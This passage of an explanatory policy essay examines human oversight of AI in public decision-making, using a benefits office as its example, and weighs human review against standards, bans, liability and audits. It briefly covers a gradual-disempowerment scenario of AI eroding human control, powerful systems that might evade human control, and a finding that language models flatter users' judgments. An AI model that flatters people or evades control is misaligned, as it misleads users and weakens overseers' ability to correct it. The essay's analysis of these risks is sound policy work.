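| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A secure post |
| Interface | Help claimants use the system | Knowledge of how it works |

These roles can conflict. An officer who spends the day explaining the software to claimants by telephone may be an excellent interface but have no time to correct the software's errors. An officer who is there for accountability may get the blame for errors she could not correct. The dispute over South Africa's draft was partly about whether a rule written for a corrective role could also guarantee 1,000 "warm bodies".

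Crootof and her co-authors also describe a trap in which legislators add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the strengths of the two will add up, although the combination has problems of its own. They propose regulating the whole system of people and machines. A statute could start by naming the officer's intended role, so that a court or inspector could ask whether she can perform it.

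*Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from LOTI, London's public-sector innovation office, explains that under UK law human review already helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated" and is also a compliance task under data protection law.

### The misleading loop and the people around it

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" often makes an AI system sound safer than it is, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound better for the environment. They trace the phrase to the control loops of remotely operated machines, in which instructions go back to where the information came from. A system that recommends refusing someone a benefit usually has no such loop, because its information comes from many places and the decision is sent somewhere else.

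The phrase also blurs the difference between being informed and being in control. Someone who asks a colleague to keep her "in the loop" about a project expects to receive news, not to approve each step. An officer who receives a copy of every refusal letter is in the loop in this sense, even if she has no power to stop the letters.

Wilson and colleagues accept that there is a real loop when a system learns from people's feedback, but point out that such loops are not designed to provide oversight. Feedback and oversight are easily confused, as in South Africa's draft, which included reinforcement learning with human feedback among its human-in-the-loop measures. In this training method, people's judgments of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. This may improve the software before an office buys it, but it doesn't give a claimant anyone to review her case.

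The criticism of the metaphor does not apply to every rule on human oversight, since Article 14 of the EU AI Act avoids the loop terms. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it is more useful to ask whether the person takes part while the system is learning or while it is making decisions, what effect she has, and what evidence there is for that effect. An office that can answer these questions may call the arrangement a loop without misleading anyone.

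A different criticism is that rules on oversight are too narrowly concerned with one person and one machine. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, including those that the professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers and with the people it affects. An officer learns to recognise unusual self-employed claims partly by discussing them with colleagues. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may lose that practice and get less criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49 per cent more often than people did.

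On this account, the office should protect time for officers to discuss difficult claims and give them direct contact with the developers. These measures are sensible, but the essay presents a theory of oversight and does not test them. Colleagues can also share a mistaken view. A law could require these discussions fairly easily, but it would be harder to ensure that anyone disagreed in them.

According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that a human in the loop should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to examine the AI system's output properly. Independence is a useful addition to the usual requirements of training, time and authority. An officer who understands the software may still hesitate to overrule it if her manager chose it and has promised that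 it will save money.

### Losing control one decision at a time

Even an informed and independent reviewer can miss a change that takes place across many decisions. Suppose the benefits software learns each year from the decisions that officers signed the year before. It first recommends refusing 20 per cent of claims, and the share rises by one percentage point a year. If the office handles 1,000 claims a month, this adds only ten refusals a month each year. Each refusal has a plausible reason, and the officers sign them. After ten years, the office refuses 30 per cent of claims, although neither the legislature nor the head of the office chose a stricter policy.

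*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a much larger version of this danger. It argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until the result was an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden advance or openly hostile AI systems. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and this dependence weakens as AI takes over the work. Governments and companies could still have a person sign every important decision while that person relied on AI for the facts, the options and the reasons.

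This argument and Brynjolfsson's both rest on the premise that people have influence partly because others need them. If the premise is right, complementarity protects people's influence as well as their wages. But an organisation needs little from a person it keeps only for her signature, so requiring signatures would not preserve much influence.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible course of events rather than measure one already under way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The scenarios also require institutions to respond too weakly to correct the trend. A legislature that noticed the rising refusal rate could change the rules, and voters could replace a government that failed to act. The argument still exposes a gap in the authority claim, because people can control each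 decision without controlling the policy. To control the policy, somebody must compare results across years and have the power to change the system's direction. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data, international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

### Standards, bans, liability and audits

Human review begins only after somebody has decided to build and use a system. Regulators have other tools that work before that decision, or on parties a reviewer cannot reach.

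A safety standard can require a developer to test for faults that nobody could see from a single file. For example, a tester can find a hidden rule against handwritten letters by running the same claims with and without such a letter, whereas an officer sees each claim only once. But the standard's writers cannot foresee every case. When a large employer closes suddenly and its workers have no payslips, an officer can accept other evidence long before anybody revises the test.

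A ban deals with uses that are wrong even when the system works and a person reviews the output. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee wants Parliament to ban subliminal techniques and the inference of people's emotions, among other uses. A reviewer could check whether software had correctly judged a claimant to be nervous, but this would not answer the objection that the office should not be judging nervousness at all. The committee would also ban the development of very powerful systems that might evade human control. Requiring a human to stay in charge of such a system would assume that people can control it, which is in doubt. Where the law permits a use, human review can do something a ban cannot, because a reviewer can sometimes tell a mistaken refusal from a justified one.

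Liability compensates the person harmed and gives the developer a reason to fix the software, which an officer cannot do. But many people never seek compensation. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 50 people a month, costing each of them 2,000 euros. The total harm is 100,000 euros a month, but if only ten people obtain compensation, the company pays 20,000. A repair that cost 30,000 euros a month and prevented every error would be well worth it to the public, but the company would lose money on it. Compensation also comes after the harm, whereas an officer who notices the mistake can pay the rent before the claimant loses her home.

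Liability rules can also create bad incentives when they depend on whether a human was involved. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This would have rewarded a company for describing its system as having a human in the loop, regardless of what that person did.

An independent auditor can examine a year of decisions without depending on the office for a salary or promotion. She could discover the ten-year rise in refusals, or find that one office refuses twice as many carers as another. South Africa's withdrawn draft would have given the public access to audits of high-stakes systems. But an annual audit may come 11 months too late for someone refused in January, and an officer can decide that person's claim, which an auditor does not usually do.

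These comparisons count against making human review the foundation of regulation. A regulator should first determine whether the use is acceptable and the system good enough, and then require a reviewer where there is evidence that one helps or where the decision needs human judgment. The broader principle that people should decide how society uses AI underlies all of these tools, since people write the standards and vote for the bans, but it is too general to determine whether an officer in a benefits office must read a file.

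The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to combine several of these tools. Its proposals include a new AI law, approval of high-risk systems before use, duties of care for developers as well as deployers, and a single regulator that could test and withdraw systems. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one regulator might lack the specialist knowledge to cover fields as different as health care and legal services. Britain's data protection regulator told the committee that it did not consider AI's challenges to privacy "insurmountable" under existing law.

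The government's reply was due by 14 November. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.
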